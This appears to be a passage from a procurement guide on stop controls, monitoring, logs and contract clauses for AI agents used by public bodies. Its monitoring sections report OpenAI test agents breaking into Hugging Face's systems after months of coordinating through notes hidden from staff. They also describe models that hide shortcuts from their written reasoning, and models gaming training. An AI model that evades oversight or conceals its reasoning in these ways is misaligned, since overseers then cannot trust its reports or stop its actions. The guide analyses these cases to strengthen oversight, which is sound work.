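Common tools for building agents don't close this gap. *Airlock* (2026) compares their stop functions. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass each other tasks, a cancellation's "success is not guaranteed", and an operator who wants to stop everything must list the tasks on each server and cancel them. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue working. LangChain's LangGraph can cancel work in bulk, but an action in another system may have started by then. Stopping work in progress is mostly "cooperative" in these tools, which means that the software has to check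 for the order and act on it, and only killing the process forces it to stop.

The in-flight entry therefore has to specify what happens to each kind of unfinished action. Letters can be held so that a person can read them and release the good ones. But if the agent is partway through changing a claimant's address, it should probably finish, since otherwise two systems will hold different addresses for the same person.

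Vendors may offer to undo the agent's work instead, but this is harder to do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines "rollback" as returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint and carrying out a compensating action, if one is available, for each step that has already taken effect. It ranks rollback as the form of interruption that requires the most from the underlying software. Software can't unsend a posted letter, so the closest compensating action is to send a second letter apologizing for the first. Returning to a checkpoint without compensating can add to the damage. In LangGraph, it reruns every later step, so a claimant might receive the same demand twice.

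Someone also has to do the compensating. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, which may be the buyer, the platform provider or both. Naming both in a specification is a poor choice, because each will wait for the other. The office should write down one name for letters and one for records.

### From the halt to the restart

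For the letter agent, the safe state mostly concerns claimants' payments. A claimant should not lose a payment for failing to answer a letter that is still in a held queue. With the three labels in the table, staff do not have to guess which claimants have heard from the office.

A requirement for a manual fallback should name the fallback and state how much work it can handle. If a clerk writes six letters an hour, the office would need 20 clerks to match the agent's 120, and it surely doesn't have that many. It can decide beforehand which letters can't wait. If one in ten has a legal deadline, two clerks can write those 12 an hour while the rest wait.

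Some ways of stopping a product can destroy the records that staff need next. Shutting down a server or revoking an account may also cut off access to the log, so the office should require a copy stored outside the product. Without a list of the letters that went out during the fault, the office can't correct them.

Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. If the agent restarts automatically after an overnight update, it undoes the manager's decision to stop it, even though nobody intended that. Anthropic restored its two withdrawn models in stages, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the government's order. Perez observes that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured restart. The office can do something similar on a small scale by restarting with one type of letter, at a reduced rate,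 and having a clerk read the first fifty before they go out.

### What a delay costs

The table gives a stop time of five minutes. To justify such a figure, the office needs only one line of arithmetic:

exposure = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + stop time)

Suppose the agent begins sending wrong letters at 9:00 and keeps up its usual 120 an hour. Staff take 4 hours to notice, 30 minutes to decide and 10 minutes to stop it. The delays add up to 4 hours and 40 minutes, and 560 letters go out. The office could reduce that number in several ways:

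| Change | Letters sent | Letters saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 0 |
| Stop in 1 minute instead of 10 | 542 | 18 |
| Decide at once instead of in 30 minutes | 500 | 60 |
| Notice in 1 hour instead of 4 | 200 | 360 |
| Cap the agent at 40 letters an hour | 187 | 373 |

Two more letters go out for every minute of delay, and most of the delay here is the time taken to notice the problem. Better monitoring therefore helps far more than a faster stop button, as it did with the tutoring agent. The cap helps slightly more, but two-thirds of the letters would have to wait, so it suits the first few weeks of use or the types of letter that can do the most harm.

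The stop time matters more when the fault is noticed and the decision to halt is made quickly. Suppose an automatic alarm goes off ten seconds into the fault and triggers the halt without waiting for a manager. With a ten-minute stop time, about 20 letters go out. Cutting the stop time to one minute still prevents 18 letters, which is now nearly nine-tenths of the total.

An agent that changed 100 records a second would make 60,000 changes during a ten-minute stop, and it might have run through the whole database before a person noticed anything. To have any chance of stopping it in time, the buyer would need an automatic alarm, and the stop time would then be the largest remaining delay. If a single action can do grave harm, such as closing a disabled person's claim, even an instant stop comes too late, so it is better to require a person to approve each such action beforehand.

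The office can also run the formula backwards. Suppose its staff could phone at most 100 people in a day to correct a mistake. The agent sends 100 letters in 50 minutes, so the office has 50 minutes to stop it. It might allow 30 minutes for noticing, 15 for deciding and 5 for stopping. The five minutes in the table come from this calculation. If the vendor can promise only ten, the office would have to cut five minutes from noticing or deciding.

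The sum counts every letter the agent sends during the fault, including the correct ones. If one in ten is wrong, 56 people have received a bad letter, though staff may have to check all 560 to find them. The sum also assumes that the agent sends letters at a steady rate. If it prints them all at six in the evening, a fault at 9:00 does no damage until six, when it affects the whole day's letters, so the office would do better to check a sample at half past five.

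### Setting the monitoring requirement

Staff need more than access to a log to notice a problem within 30 minutes. The office has to specify which events the log covers, how soon staff can see them, what triggers an alert, how long the log is kept and who reads it.

The log should cover what the agent does as well as what it writes. It should record the recipient, type, amount and time of each letter, every change to a case file and every failed action. It should also record changes to the product itself, because a new version may be the cause when letters go wrong. StateTech reports that GovRAMP already treats adding generative AI within a product's data boundary as a significant change and notifies participating agencies. Entries should reach the office within about five minutes, since a log that arrives overnight is too late for a 30-minute limit. At least one count should come from a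 system that the office runs, so that it can investigate if, for example, its mailing system shows 131 letters and the vendor's log shows 120.

A useful alert can be simple. Suppose about six of the agent's 120 hourly letters normally demand repayment, and an alert goes off when the number in the past hour reaches 15. If demands arrive at random, chance alone would produce that many in about one hour in 700. If a fault turned every letter into a demand, the alert would go off within 15 letters, or seven and a half minutes. With the original 30 minutes for deciding and 10 for stopping, the exposure would be 95 letters instead of 560.

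This alert would miss a fault that put wrong amounts into a normal number of letters. To catch that, a clerk has to compare a sample of letters with their case files. If one letter in five is wrong, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one wrong letter. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is under 10%, and the agency will probably first learn of the fault when a claimant phones.

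The European Union's six months is a sensible minimum time to keep the log. A benefits office should keep it for at least as long as claimants have to appeal, because an appeal may reveal a fault.

The named reader is the most important entry for buyers to fill in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads". If a leading AI developer can miss months of activity by its own agents, a benefits office can't assume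 that someone will read the logs without being assigned to.

The reader also has to be at work while the agent is running. If the office is empty from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. and the agent runs all night, an agent that develops a fault at closing time will send 1,680 letters before anyone arrives. The cheapest remedy is to run the agent only when its reader is on duty.

Someone who reads an alert promptly may still hesitate, so the specification should define what happens if nobody decides. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule that OpenAI adopted for its own systems after the break-in. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, the process halts. The benefits office could adopt the same rule with its own limit of 15 minutes. The agent would then stop by default, and the manager would need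 a reason to let it continue.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A vendor may offer a summary of this text as monitoring, and buyers may be tempted to accept it because a paragraph on why the agent sent a letter is much easier to read than a log.

Such text can mislead, though. If a developer accidentally penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would wrongly think the model's behaviour had improved. A school or hospital cannot know whether the developer behind its product has made this mistake.

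Written reasoning does have some value. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that reading it has helped researchers catch models gaming their training. The paper also lists reasons to expect it to become less informative, including accidental pressure on it during training and new designs that don't use it. This may already be happening. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, says the company's ability to rely on this form of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". An explanation that was fairly reliable when the office signed the contract could become less so after the vendor switches to a newer model.

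Buyers often can't see a model's raw reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google stopped showing developers the raw reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, a change some of them called a "massive regression". A vendor that builds on such a model can't pass the full reasoning on to its customers.

The office can still use explanations as leads. If a summary mentions that the agent guessed a claimant's income, a clerk should open the file. But a summary that mentions nothing odd is not evidence that the agent worked correctly, so the specification should base every alert and check on records of what the agent did.

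### When stopping does the harm

Perez points out that an escalator that halts without warning can injure its riders, and stopping some AI products suddenly can also injure people. In a hypothetical hospital, an agent reads laboratory results and pages the doctor on call whenever one is dangerous, about six times an hour. Laboratory staff used to phone these results through, but they stopped when the hospital began using the agent. One night the agent starts sending a third of its pages to a doctor who has gone home.

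A nurse notices and halts the agent at once, following the procedure. It takes 40 minutes to get the laboratory phoning results again, and during that time four dangerous results reach nobody. If the agent had kept running, one or two would have failed to reach anyone, so the prompt halt made things worse.

The hospital should therefore specify that a halt order first alerts the laboratory, staff there begin phoning every dangerous result, the nurse in charge confirms that the calls are coming through, and then the agent stops. Process plants already do this, which Perez calls a "sequenced shutdown". The stop time now includes the handover, so the hospital has to keep the handover short, perhaps by training one person on each shift to start the calls within ten minutes.

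That sequence would be a mistake if the agent's messages were themselves dangerous, such as telling patients to double a dose. Silence would then be better than another message, and the hospital would want to stop the agent immediately. The hospital needs both controls, and a short list of the faults that call for each, so that a nurse at three in the morning doesn't have to work out which one to use.

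The hospital must also decide what happens if the stop control breaks. OpenAI built its system to halt all model output in that case, which makes sense in a research laboratory, where an idle job mainly wastes time and money. In the hospital, the same design would stop pages to doctors even though nobody ordered it. That may still be preferable to an agent that nobody can stop, provided the missing pages trigger a separate alarm. The hospital laboratory's system could raise one whenever it records a dangerous result and no doctor has acknowledged a page within five minutes.

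## Writing the contract clauses

The benefits office's nine entries will bind the vendor only if they become part of the contract. The office can start from AI clauses published by the European Commission, a British society of technology lawyers and the US government, all of which deal with stopping a product. But none of them sets a time limit in minutes, and a buyer that copies one unchanged will get a promise that is hard to enforce.

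The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a free working document for public bodies, not the Commission's official position. It turns much of the AI Act's wording into contract terms, so a European buyer can require the Act's stop button now instead of waiting until December 2027. The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) offers most of its clauses in two versions, one favouring the supplier of a ready-made product and the other favouring a customer that has commissioned its own product.

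The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through. In June, GSA replaced its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, with a narrower proposal.

| Question | EU model clauses | British clause S1.8, for suppliers | British clause C1.8, for customers | US drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the stop control? | The people who oversee the product | The vendor | Unclear, but it must work on the customer's instruction | Unclear; the vendor provides "a means" of intervention |
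| What triggers a stop? | Left open | The vendor reasonably thinks it necessary, or the law requires it | The customer's instruction, and any events listed in a schedule | "Performance issues", for suspending use |
| How fast? | No figure | No figure | "Immediately" | No figure |
| Who pays? | The vendor, unless the parties agree otherwise | The customer gets no refund or compensation | For the parties to settle | No rule for a stop |
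| What proof does the vendor owe? | Its own tests and conformity check, and help with audits | None | Test records and logs, under companion clauses | Documents on request, and tools for the government's own tests |
| What remedy follows? | A deadline to fix defects, then default | None for the customer | Missing logs count against the vendor, under a companion clause | Suspension of use |

### Who can stop the product

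The two British versions differ on who controls the "circuit-breaker" that stops the system. Under S1.8, the supplier may use it whenever the supplier reasonably considers this necessary, or to comply with the law. The customer gets no refund and has no equivalent right to stop the system. Under C1.8, the supplier must build in a circuit-breaker that can stop the system immediately on the customer's instructions.

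A vendor has good reasons to want S1.8. If it learns that its agent is sending false letters for one customer, it should be able to stop the agent everywhere without asking each customer first. But the Society for Computers & Law expects suppliers to resist any duty to give notice beforehand. In the hospital described earlier, pages to doctors could then stop at three in the morning without anyone in the laboratory knowing to start phoning. A buyer can accept the vendor's right to stop the product but still insist on an alert at the same moment and refuse to pay for the hours when the product is off.

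C1.8 is much better for buyers, though it needs two corrections. A vendor could satisfy "upon Customer's instructions" with a phone line to its engineers, so a buyer that wants its own stop button has to specify one in the contract. The clause also uses "and" to join the customer's instructions to an optional phrase about circumstances listed in a schedule, so a vendor could argue that it must stop the product only when both conditions hold. Changing "and" to "or" makes either condition sufficient.

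The EU clauses give control of the stop button to whoever oversees the product, usually the buyer's staff, but they also include loopholes copied from the AI Act. A buyer can close these in its own contract by deleting "as appropriate and proportionate" and requiring that staff be able to interrupt the product as well as intervene in its operation.

GSA's March draft requires "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", but the minimum features it lists provide only traceability: a summary of the steps the system took, its reasons for choosing a model, and the sources it retrieved. Elsewhere, the draft lets the government suspend use of the system until the vendor has dealt with performance issues, but none of the listed features is a control for stopping the system.

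The draft may even interfere with the vendor's own ability to stop the system. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor that halts a misbehaving agent under its own safety policy could reasonably wonder whether it has broken the contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June version keeps this prohibition. Adding a sentence that allows emergency stops would remove the doubt.

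### How fast, and in what condition

"Immediately" looks strict, but C1.8 does not fix when the clock starts or which event stops it, so the buyer has to add both.

The same clause offers two speeds for returning to an earlier version of the product, "immediately" or "as soon as reasonably practicable". The second could mean an hour or a week, depending on how busy the vendor's engineers are. Rolling back also requires the vendor to have kept the old versions, and C1.8 has blanks for how many and for how long. The Society for Computers & Law warns that this costs money and may be impossible if the supplier doesn't also maintain the system. It is harder still with an online product, because the vendor usually runs one version for all its customers. A buyer of such a product would do better to focus its bargaining on the pause.

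The European Commission's clauses require the product to halt "in a safe state" but do not define that state. The natural place for a definition is Annex F, on human oversight, which contains only a heading and a one-sentence request for a description. The paragraph that makes Annex F binding is optional, so the benefits office should keep it and paste the office's nine entries into the annex. This would add a five-minute limit and a held queue to the general duty.

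The vendor would then have to keep the product compliant with the entries from delivery until the contract ends. A stop control that broke in the second year would be a breach, even if it had worked at delivery.

### What the vendor has to prove

Under the EU clauses, "delivery" takes place when the vendor tells the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions and is ready for use, which leaves the vendor to judge its own product. A buyer should change this definition so that delivery happens only after the buyer's staff have watched the product pass a test.

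Before delivery, the vendor must test whether the product complies with the clauses, using measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. If the buyer asks, the vendor must run these tests in the buyer's own environment. The clauses cover the stop button, so the buyer can ask for it to be tested there too, and should, because a test on the vendor's servers can't show whether letters keep leaving the office's mailing system after someone presses the button.

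The vendor also checks its own quality system, technical documents and design process in a conformity assessment. This assessment is much weaker evidence than a test in which the buyer times how long the system takes to stop.

GSA's March draft would let an agency run automated assessments of the live system at any time, using its own benchmarks, and would require the vendor to supply the tools. The assessments could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors the government chooses, which could arguably include a test of whether the system can be stopped.

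The agency doesn't have to reveal its benchmarks. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objects that vendors can't tell whether they comply with tests they haven't seen. Secrecy makes some sense for a test of truthfulness, since a vendor could tune its product to known questions. But it has no value for a stop test, because a vendor that makes its product stop within five minutes in order to pass has done what the buyer wanted.

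#### Logs

The European Commission's clauses require automatic logging but make the buyer's real-time access to the logs optional. If the contract leaves out that access, the vendor keeps the logs, and the only fixed date for handing them over is the end of the contract. The buyer could ask for them sooner as evidence of compliance, but an office that wants to notice wrong letters within 30 minutes can't rely on requests and needs the real-time access in its contract.

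GSA's drafts give agencies more ownership because they treat logs as government data. But they exclude system-level data with no government context, such as processing times, so an agency should specify that the time of each action belongs in the log. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, asks GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to let vendors keep ownership of security logs and usage metrics that contain no government data.

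The June version requires audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data", to keep vendors' staff from reading government files. This protects privacy, but such a log might show that an agent sent 120 letters without showing what they said. The vendor's staff could not spot a wrong letter from it, so an agency would need a fuller log that only its own people can open.

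The best idea in any of these texts is an optional paragraph in the British clause on logging, C1.20. If the system fails to record what the schedule requires, or the supplier fails to give reasonable access to it, the contract presumes that the missing information would have proved the customer's point, though the supplier can try to show otherwise.

Suppose the letter agent's log has a gap of 20 minutes after a halt order, and the office believes that the agent kept sending letters. Normally the office would have to prove that the agent kept running, but under C1.20 the vendor would have to prove that it had stopped. This would give the vendor a strong reason to keep its logs complete, though the office would still need to show that the letters caused a loss.

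### When the stop fails

The EU clauses require a vendor to take corrective action immediately if it has reason to think its product doesn't comply. If the buyer suspects a problem that the vendor denies, the buyer can order an audit once per calendar year, or after any substantial modification. The buyer records the defects in a report and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing them. A vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default, meaning it is in breach without further notice.

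The buyer pays any auditor it hires. It also pays the vendor's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the vendor has failed to meet its obligations. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions, which could concern a vendor more than having to cover the costs.

This is a sensible way to deal with poor documentation, but it is slow for a broken stop control. An office that discovers in March that the control doesn't work will want to keep the agent off in April while waiting for a repair. The European Commission's clauses do not settle whether the office must pay for April. They are only a schedule to a larger agreement, which has to settle that question.

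GSA's drafts create only one financial penalty. A vendor may have to pay "decommissioning" costs, the costs of taking its product out of service, if the government ends the contract because the product breaches the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require a system to be truthful and politically neutral. The penalty does not cover the failure of a stop control.

The June version softened the penalty. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the vendor now pays only if it fails to fix the problem after a specific written notice, and that the government must explain its reasons. GSA also capped the penalty at a percentage of the contract's value but left the percentage blank.

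The Association for Competitive Technology complains that the draft sets no minimum time between notice and termination, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggests 30 or 60 days. Vendors are right to want a fixed period. But if the stop control is faulty, the buyer should be free to keep the product off and stop paying until the vendor has repaired it. An agent that sends 120 letters an hour would send 172,800 if it were left running during a 60-day repair period.

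### Promises that depend on other companies

The March draft made the vendor responsible for every company behind its product. Industry asked for more time to comment, and GSA put off adding the clause to its main government-wide contract, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The June version applies only to large language models that process government data. It exempts models embedded in common commercial products and models that are incidental to the purchase. Vendors do not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

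A stop test doesn't require any of those secrets, so the last change does buyers little harm here. The exemptions could matter more. The Association for Competitive Technology points out that the draft is unclear about what happens when a vendor adds a language model to an existing product and the model later becomes central to it.

The revised draft from June seems to keep the oversight requirement. OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors* lists "human oversight and intervention" among the draft's requirements. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that commenters at a public session on 14 July criticised the draft for requiring only summaries of a system's intermediate steps. They thought summaries might give a false sense of security and preferred access to the full reasoning. Full reasoning would be better evidence than summaries, but a record of the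 product's actions would be better still.

According to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026), the vendor must supply tools that let the government keep records of processing if they are commercially available and technically feasible. An agency that needs a particular log should therefore name it in the order.

GSA now divides the supply chain into four roles: the model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. This division replaces the March draft's single duty. The main vendor must either pass the relevant duties on to each party or get a statement from each that it has met them.

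The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replies that neither option works, because large model developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and don't sign statements for individual contracts. The draft also requires 30 days' notice before a vendor changes its model, yet a vendor may learn of a change only when the developer publishes release notes. GSA officials accepted at the July session that the main difficulty is deciding who is responsible for each duty.

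The contractors have a good case on changes to the model, which they don't control, but a poor one on stopping the product. A vendor runs the software that sends letters, so it can stop sending them without the developer's permission. The Coalition itself asks GSA to limit vendors' duties to what they can control, and a stop control, a held queue and a log of actions all fall within that limit.

A buyer can therefore make the duty to stop absolute but be more flexible about notice of upstream changes. It might accept notice within one working day of the vendor learning about a change. The Coalition also proposes that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those that have accepted them. That seems well worth trying, since GSA has far more bargaining power than a small vendor.

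The June text is a proposal, published in the Federal Register as GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Comments closed on 3 August. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) notes that GSA may proceed through formal rulemaking or through a "deviation", which would let it use the clause without waiting for a full change to the regulations. Until GSA takes one of those steps, the drafts bind nobody, but buyers can use their wording.

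### "Good industry practice" and the empty schedule

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, objects that clauses of this kind rest on undefined "good industry practice". The objection applies to much of the British text. The customer's version requires the supplier to follow Good Industry Practice when it explains the system's outputs, tests for discrimination, manages security risks and writes the user manual, but leaves the term for the parties to define. The Society for Computers & Law concedes that the standard may be difficult to benchmark for AI suppliers and advises buyers to add specific requirements.

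Industry practice would be an especially weak standard for stopping agents, because the common agent-building tools do not reliably cancel work in progress. A vendor could follow industry practice and still leave the office with an agent that keeps sending letters after staff try to stop it.

Defenders of such clauses can rightly reply that a schedule fills the gap for stopping. C1.8 doesn't mention good industry practice, and a clerk can time whether an agent met a five-minute limit without knowing what other vendors offer. The reply is less convincing for discrimination or explanations, where someone has to choose a measure and decide what result is good enough. A small office may not employ anyone who can do that. The EU clauses have a similar weakness, since they use "appropriate" where the British ones use "good industry practice".

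Even for stopping, somebody has to fill in the schedule. If a busy office leaves this to the vendor, the vendor may write that customers can request a suspension by submitting a support ticket, which would leave the office without a useful stop control. The office should fill in the stop time, the means of stopping and the treatment of unsent letters before the vendor sees the draft.

### When the vendor won't change its terms

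A village school that wants forty licences for a tutoring agent will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms, because reviewing a special contract could cost the vendor more than the sale is worth. Some requests would mean changing the product for one customer, and the vendor may have agreed to a developer's terms that it can't change. The Association for Competitive Technology warns that companies raise their prices to cover vague or unpredictable obligations, so a small buyer does best to ask for a few precise things that cost the vendor little.

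The supplier's version of the British clauses shows how one-sided standard terms can be. It lets the supplier update the product without notice and decide whether to keep logs. The customer also accepts that the supplier has made no promises about how the product works beyond those in the specification. If a salesperson demonstrates an off switch that the specification doesn't mention, a school may have no claim if an update removes it.

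The school can ask the vendor to attach its help page about the off switch to the order, as part of the specification. A vendor that already publishes such a page, as Instructure does for its Canvas agent, would find it awkward to refuse, because the school would only be asking it to promise to keep an existing feature.

Any addition like this has to override the vendor's online terms. Contracts often include an order of precedence that sets which document applies when two conflict. GSA's drafts put the AI clause in the highest tier, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected strongly. A school can get the same protection with one sentence that gives its one-page addition precedence over the vendor's online terms.

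The school doesn't need the vendor's agreement to use its own switches, such as revoking a login or blocking a connection, but it should still try to get a clause confirming that using them is not a breach. Under the Society for Computers & Law's supplier-friendly terms, the customer must follow the vendor's reasonable instructions and help it to resolve problems. A vendor might complain that a customer who cut the connection had done neither.

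Small buyers can also use the bargaining power of larger ones. If a school buys through a framework agreement, the time to ask for a stop clause is before the lead body publishes its tender. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses, and the GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American public agencies, publishes a vendor agreement. If a school proposes text that other public bodies already use, the vendor may be more willing to consider it than clauses the school wrote itself.

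If the vendor refuses every clause, the school can still limit what the product can do. It might let the tutoring agent draft messages for a teacher to send, and give it no access to the gradebook. The school would lose some of the convenience it was paying for, but an agent that can't send messages can't leave three hundred of them in a queue, even if the contract has no clause to prevent it.

### A specimen clause

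The following clause for the benefits office's letter agent is an illustration, not legal advice. A lawyer would need to fit it to the rest of the contract and to local law, and another buyer would need its own figures. The vendor will probably resist paragraphs 7 and 8, on fees and ending the contract. The office could compromise on the amounts and periods in those paragraphs, but it should not compromise on the first four. It must also be ready to hold back any letters that have already reached its own mailing system, which the vendor doesn't control.

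1. The Buyer may stop the Product, or any one type of letter, at any time and for any reason. It may use a setting in its own account, revoke the Product's login to the mailing system, or call a telephone line that the Vendor staffs whenever the Product is running. None of these is a breach of contract.
2. The Product must send nothing to the mailing system more than five minutes after the Buyer changes the setting, revokes the login or begins the call. It must hold every unsent letter until the Buyer releases or deletes it.
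3. The Product must finish or reverse any change to a case file that it has begun, and must then show every case as "sent", "held" or "not started". Only the Buyer may restart the Product.
4. The Vendor must give the Buyer a record of each letter and each change to a case file within five minutes of the event, including while the Product is off. If part of the record is missing, the Vendor must prove that the Product did not do what the Buyer alleges it did during that time.
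5. The Buyer may test paragraphs 1 to 4 before accepting the Product, after any significant change, and up to four times a year. The Vendor must help without charge. The Buyer need not accept or pay for the Product until it passes the first test.
6. The Vendor may stop the Product to prevent harm or obey the law. It must telephone the Buyer's duty manager beforehand or, if waiting would be dangerous, at the same moment.
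7. The Buyer owes no fee for any period when the Product is off because of a fault in the Product, a breach of this clause, or a decision by the Vendor or one of its suppliers.
8. If the Product breaches paragraph 2, in a test or in real use, the Vendor has ten working days to repair it, and the Buyer may keep it off until then. If the Vendor misses that deadline, or the Product breaches paragraph 2 again within a year, the Buyer may end the contract without charge.
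9. The Vendor must give 30 days' notice of any change to the underlying model. If the Vendor learns of the change too late to do so, it must tell the Buyer within one working day of learning.
10. This clause overrides all the Vendor's other terms. A failure by one of the Vendor's suppliers does not excuse a breach of paragraphs 1 to 4.

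## Questioning vendors before the award

Before it chooses a vendor, the benefits office should find out whether the letter agent can stop within five minutes. It can ask during the tender, usually by sending every bidder the same written questionnaire. Staff then compare the answers and follow up on the gaps.

The choice of questions matters because vendors volunteer little information, as Johnson and colleagues found. The answers are a vendor's claims about its own product, so they are most useful when they are specific enough to test. For example, a clerk can time a shutdown to check the claim that "the agent stops within two minutes", unlike a general assurance such as "we take oversight seriously", which nobody can disprove.

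### What the standard forms cover

Many US universities question vendors with the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), a free form from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education. Version 4 has 321 questions, 32 of them on AI, according to *HECVAT 4.0*, a guide from SaltyCloud, a company that sells assessment software. The AI questions appear only if the product has AI features or will have them within 12 months.

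Two of these questions concern switching AI off. One is whether customers can disable AI features for their whole account or for individual users. HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*, from a website that explains the form to vendors, presents this mainly as a way for customers to follow their own AI policies. The other is whether, in an emergency, the vendor can disable AI features "in a timely manner", as SaltyCloud puts it. HECVAT Pro's *Emergency AI Feature Shutdown* describes this as an "emergency stop button" for the vendor. A vendor could truthfully answer yes to both questions even if the university's own setting is slow to take effect and only the vendor's engineers can stop the AI quickly.

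A busy reviewer may never read the emergency question, because a "lite" review would probably leave it out. Lite reviews cover only the starred questions, which carry the most weight in the score, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*. HECVAT Pro lists the emergency question as "Standard", with a weight of 5 out of 10. The question has little effect on the score in a full review either. If all 321 questions applied and counted equally, a product with no emergency stop would lose about 0.3% of its score. The form lets reviewers change a question's importance, so universities can raise this one themselves.

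According to HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Audit Logging Requirements*, the HECVAT also includes a question about logs of who used the AI, when, and what they did. UpGuard (2026), which also sells assessment software, has a HECVAT checklist that includes human intervention in a language model's high-risk actions.

GovRAMP's *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026), a form for cloud vendors, has the clearest questions about switching AI off. The vendor has to state whether its AI functions are mandatory, whether customers can disable the optional ones without losing the core product, and which settings do this. GovRAMP defines "administrator" as the government customer's own administrator, so a vendor can't answer yes because its staff can turn the AI off. The form also covers logs, delaying a model update and returning to an earlier version. But vendors have to keep each answer under 500 characters,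 and no question covers how long the AI takes to turn off or what happens to unfinished tasks.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open questions, none about switching the product off. Vendors explain how they monitor the tool and say whether a person can overwrite its outputs and whether customers can stay on an older model. Logs come up only indirectly, when the form gives ways to "retroactively review past system actions" as an example of how agencies might flag problems. The question about overwriting suits a product that makes a recommendation and waits for someone to accept it, but not the letter agent, because a clerk can't overwrite a letter that is already in the post.

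Virginia's state agencies complete the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* whenever they buy AI from a vendor. Staff record whether the vendor logs the model's queries and outputs, monitors for "anomalous behavior" and can return to a previous version. For high-risk systems, the state must also have a chance to test model updates before they go live. The plan forbids agencies to use an unexplainable system for decisions, but it has no question about turning a system off, overriding it or measuring how long it takes to stop. Agencies make commitments about oversight in a separate impact assessment, but they usually write it before choosing a product, so an agency could promise oversight and then buy a system that nobody on its staff can stop.

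The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. State of AI, an anonymous reference site, dates version 1.0.2 to October 2025. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* also advises customers to review how they assess their providers and to monitor controls such as incident logging. A buyer that receives a completed AI-CAIQ can search it for "disable", "halt" and "log", then ask the vendor about anything the answers leave out.

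| Form | Switching AI off | Overriding the product | Logs | Stop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECVAT 4 | Yes, by account or user, and in an emergency | Human intervention in high-risk actions | User, date and action | Only "in a timely manner" |
| GovRAMP addendum | Yes, by the buyer's own administrator | No | Whether administrators can see when AI was used | No |
| GovAI FactSheet | No | Whether a person can overwrite outputs | Only indirectly | No |
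| Virginia's plan | No | No | Queries and outputs | No |

A buyer can keep whichever of these forms it already uses, but it will need to add a page of its own questions about stopping the product.

### What vendors wrote in the boxes

Kuehnert and colleagues, most at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two of the researchers separately scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure.

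Vendors did best on intended use and limitations, where 16 of the 39 got top marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. Vendors reported no performance results in 21 forms, although 18 of those forms mentioned a metric.

The examples show that vendors could answer a question with very little information. One claimed that its chatbot had "high accuracy" in internal tests and scored 1. Another reported 79.5% precision against a target of 90% and scored 2 because it didn't explain how it had measured precision. No vendor scored 3 for its performance metrics. When asked about governance, many left fields blank, supplied broken links or wrote that their processes were still "in progress".

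The study's four scoring categories were intended use, governance, training data and evaluation. It did not score interruptibility, so it is only indirect evidence about stop controls, but it gives a buyer good reason to expect vague answers to open questions.

The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because the vendors in it had joined a voluntary effort to disclose more. But the scoring scale was not designed for this form, and a low score may reflect what a vendor could safely publish rather than what it knew. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition whose form they were studying. This gave them access to people who rarely talk to academics, but those who took part may have been the more cooperative ones.

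### Why the answers read like advertisements

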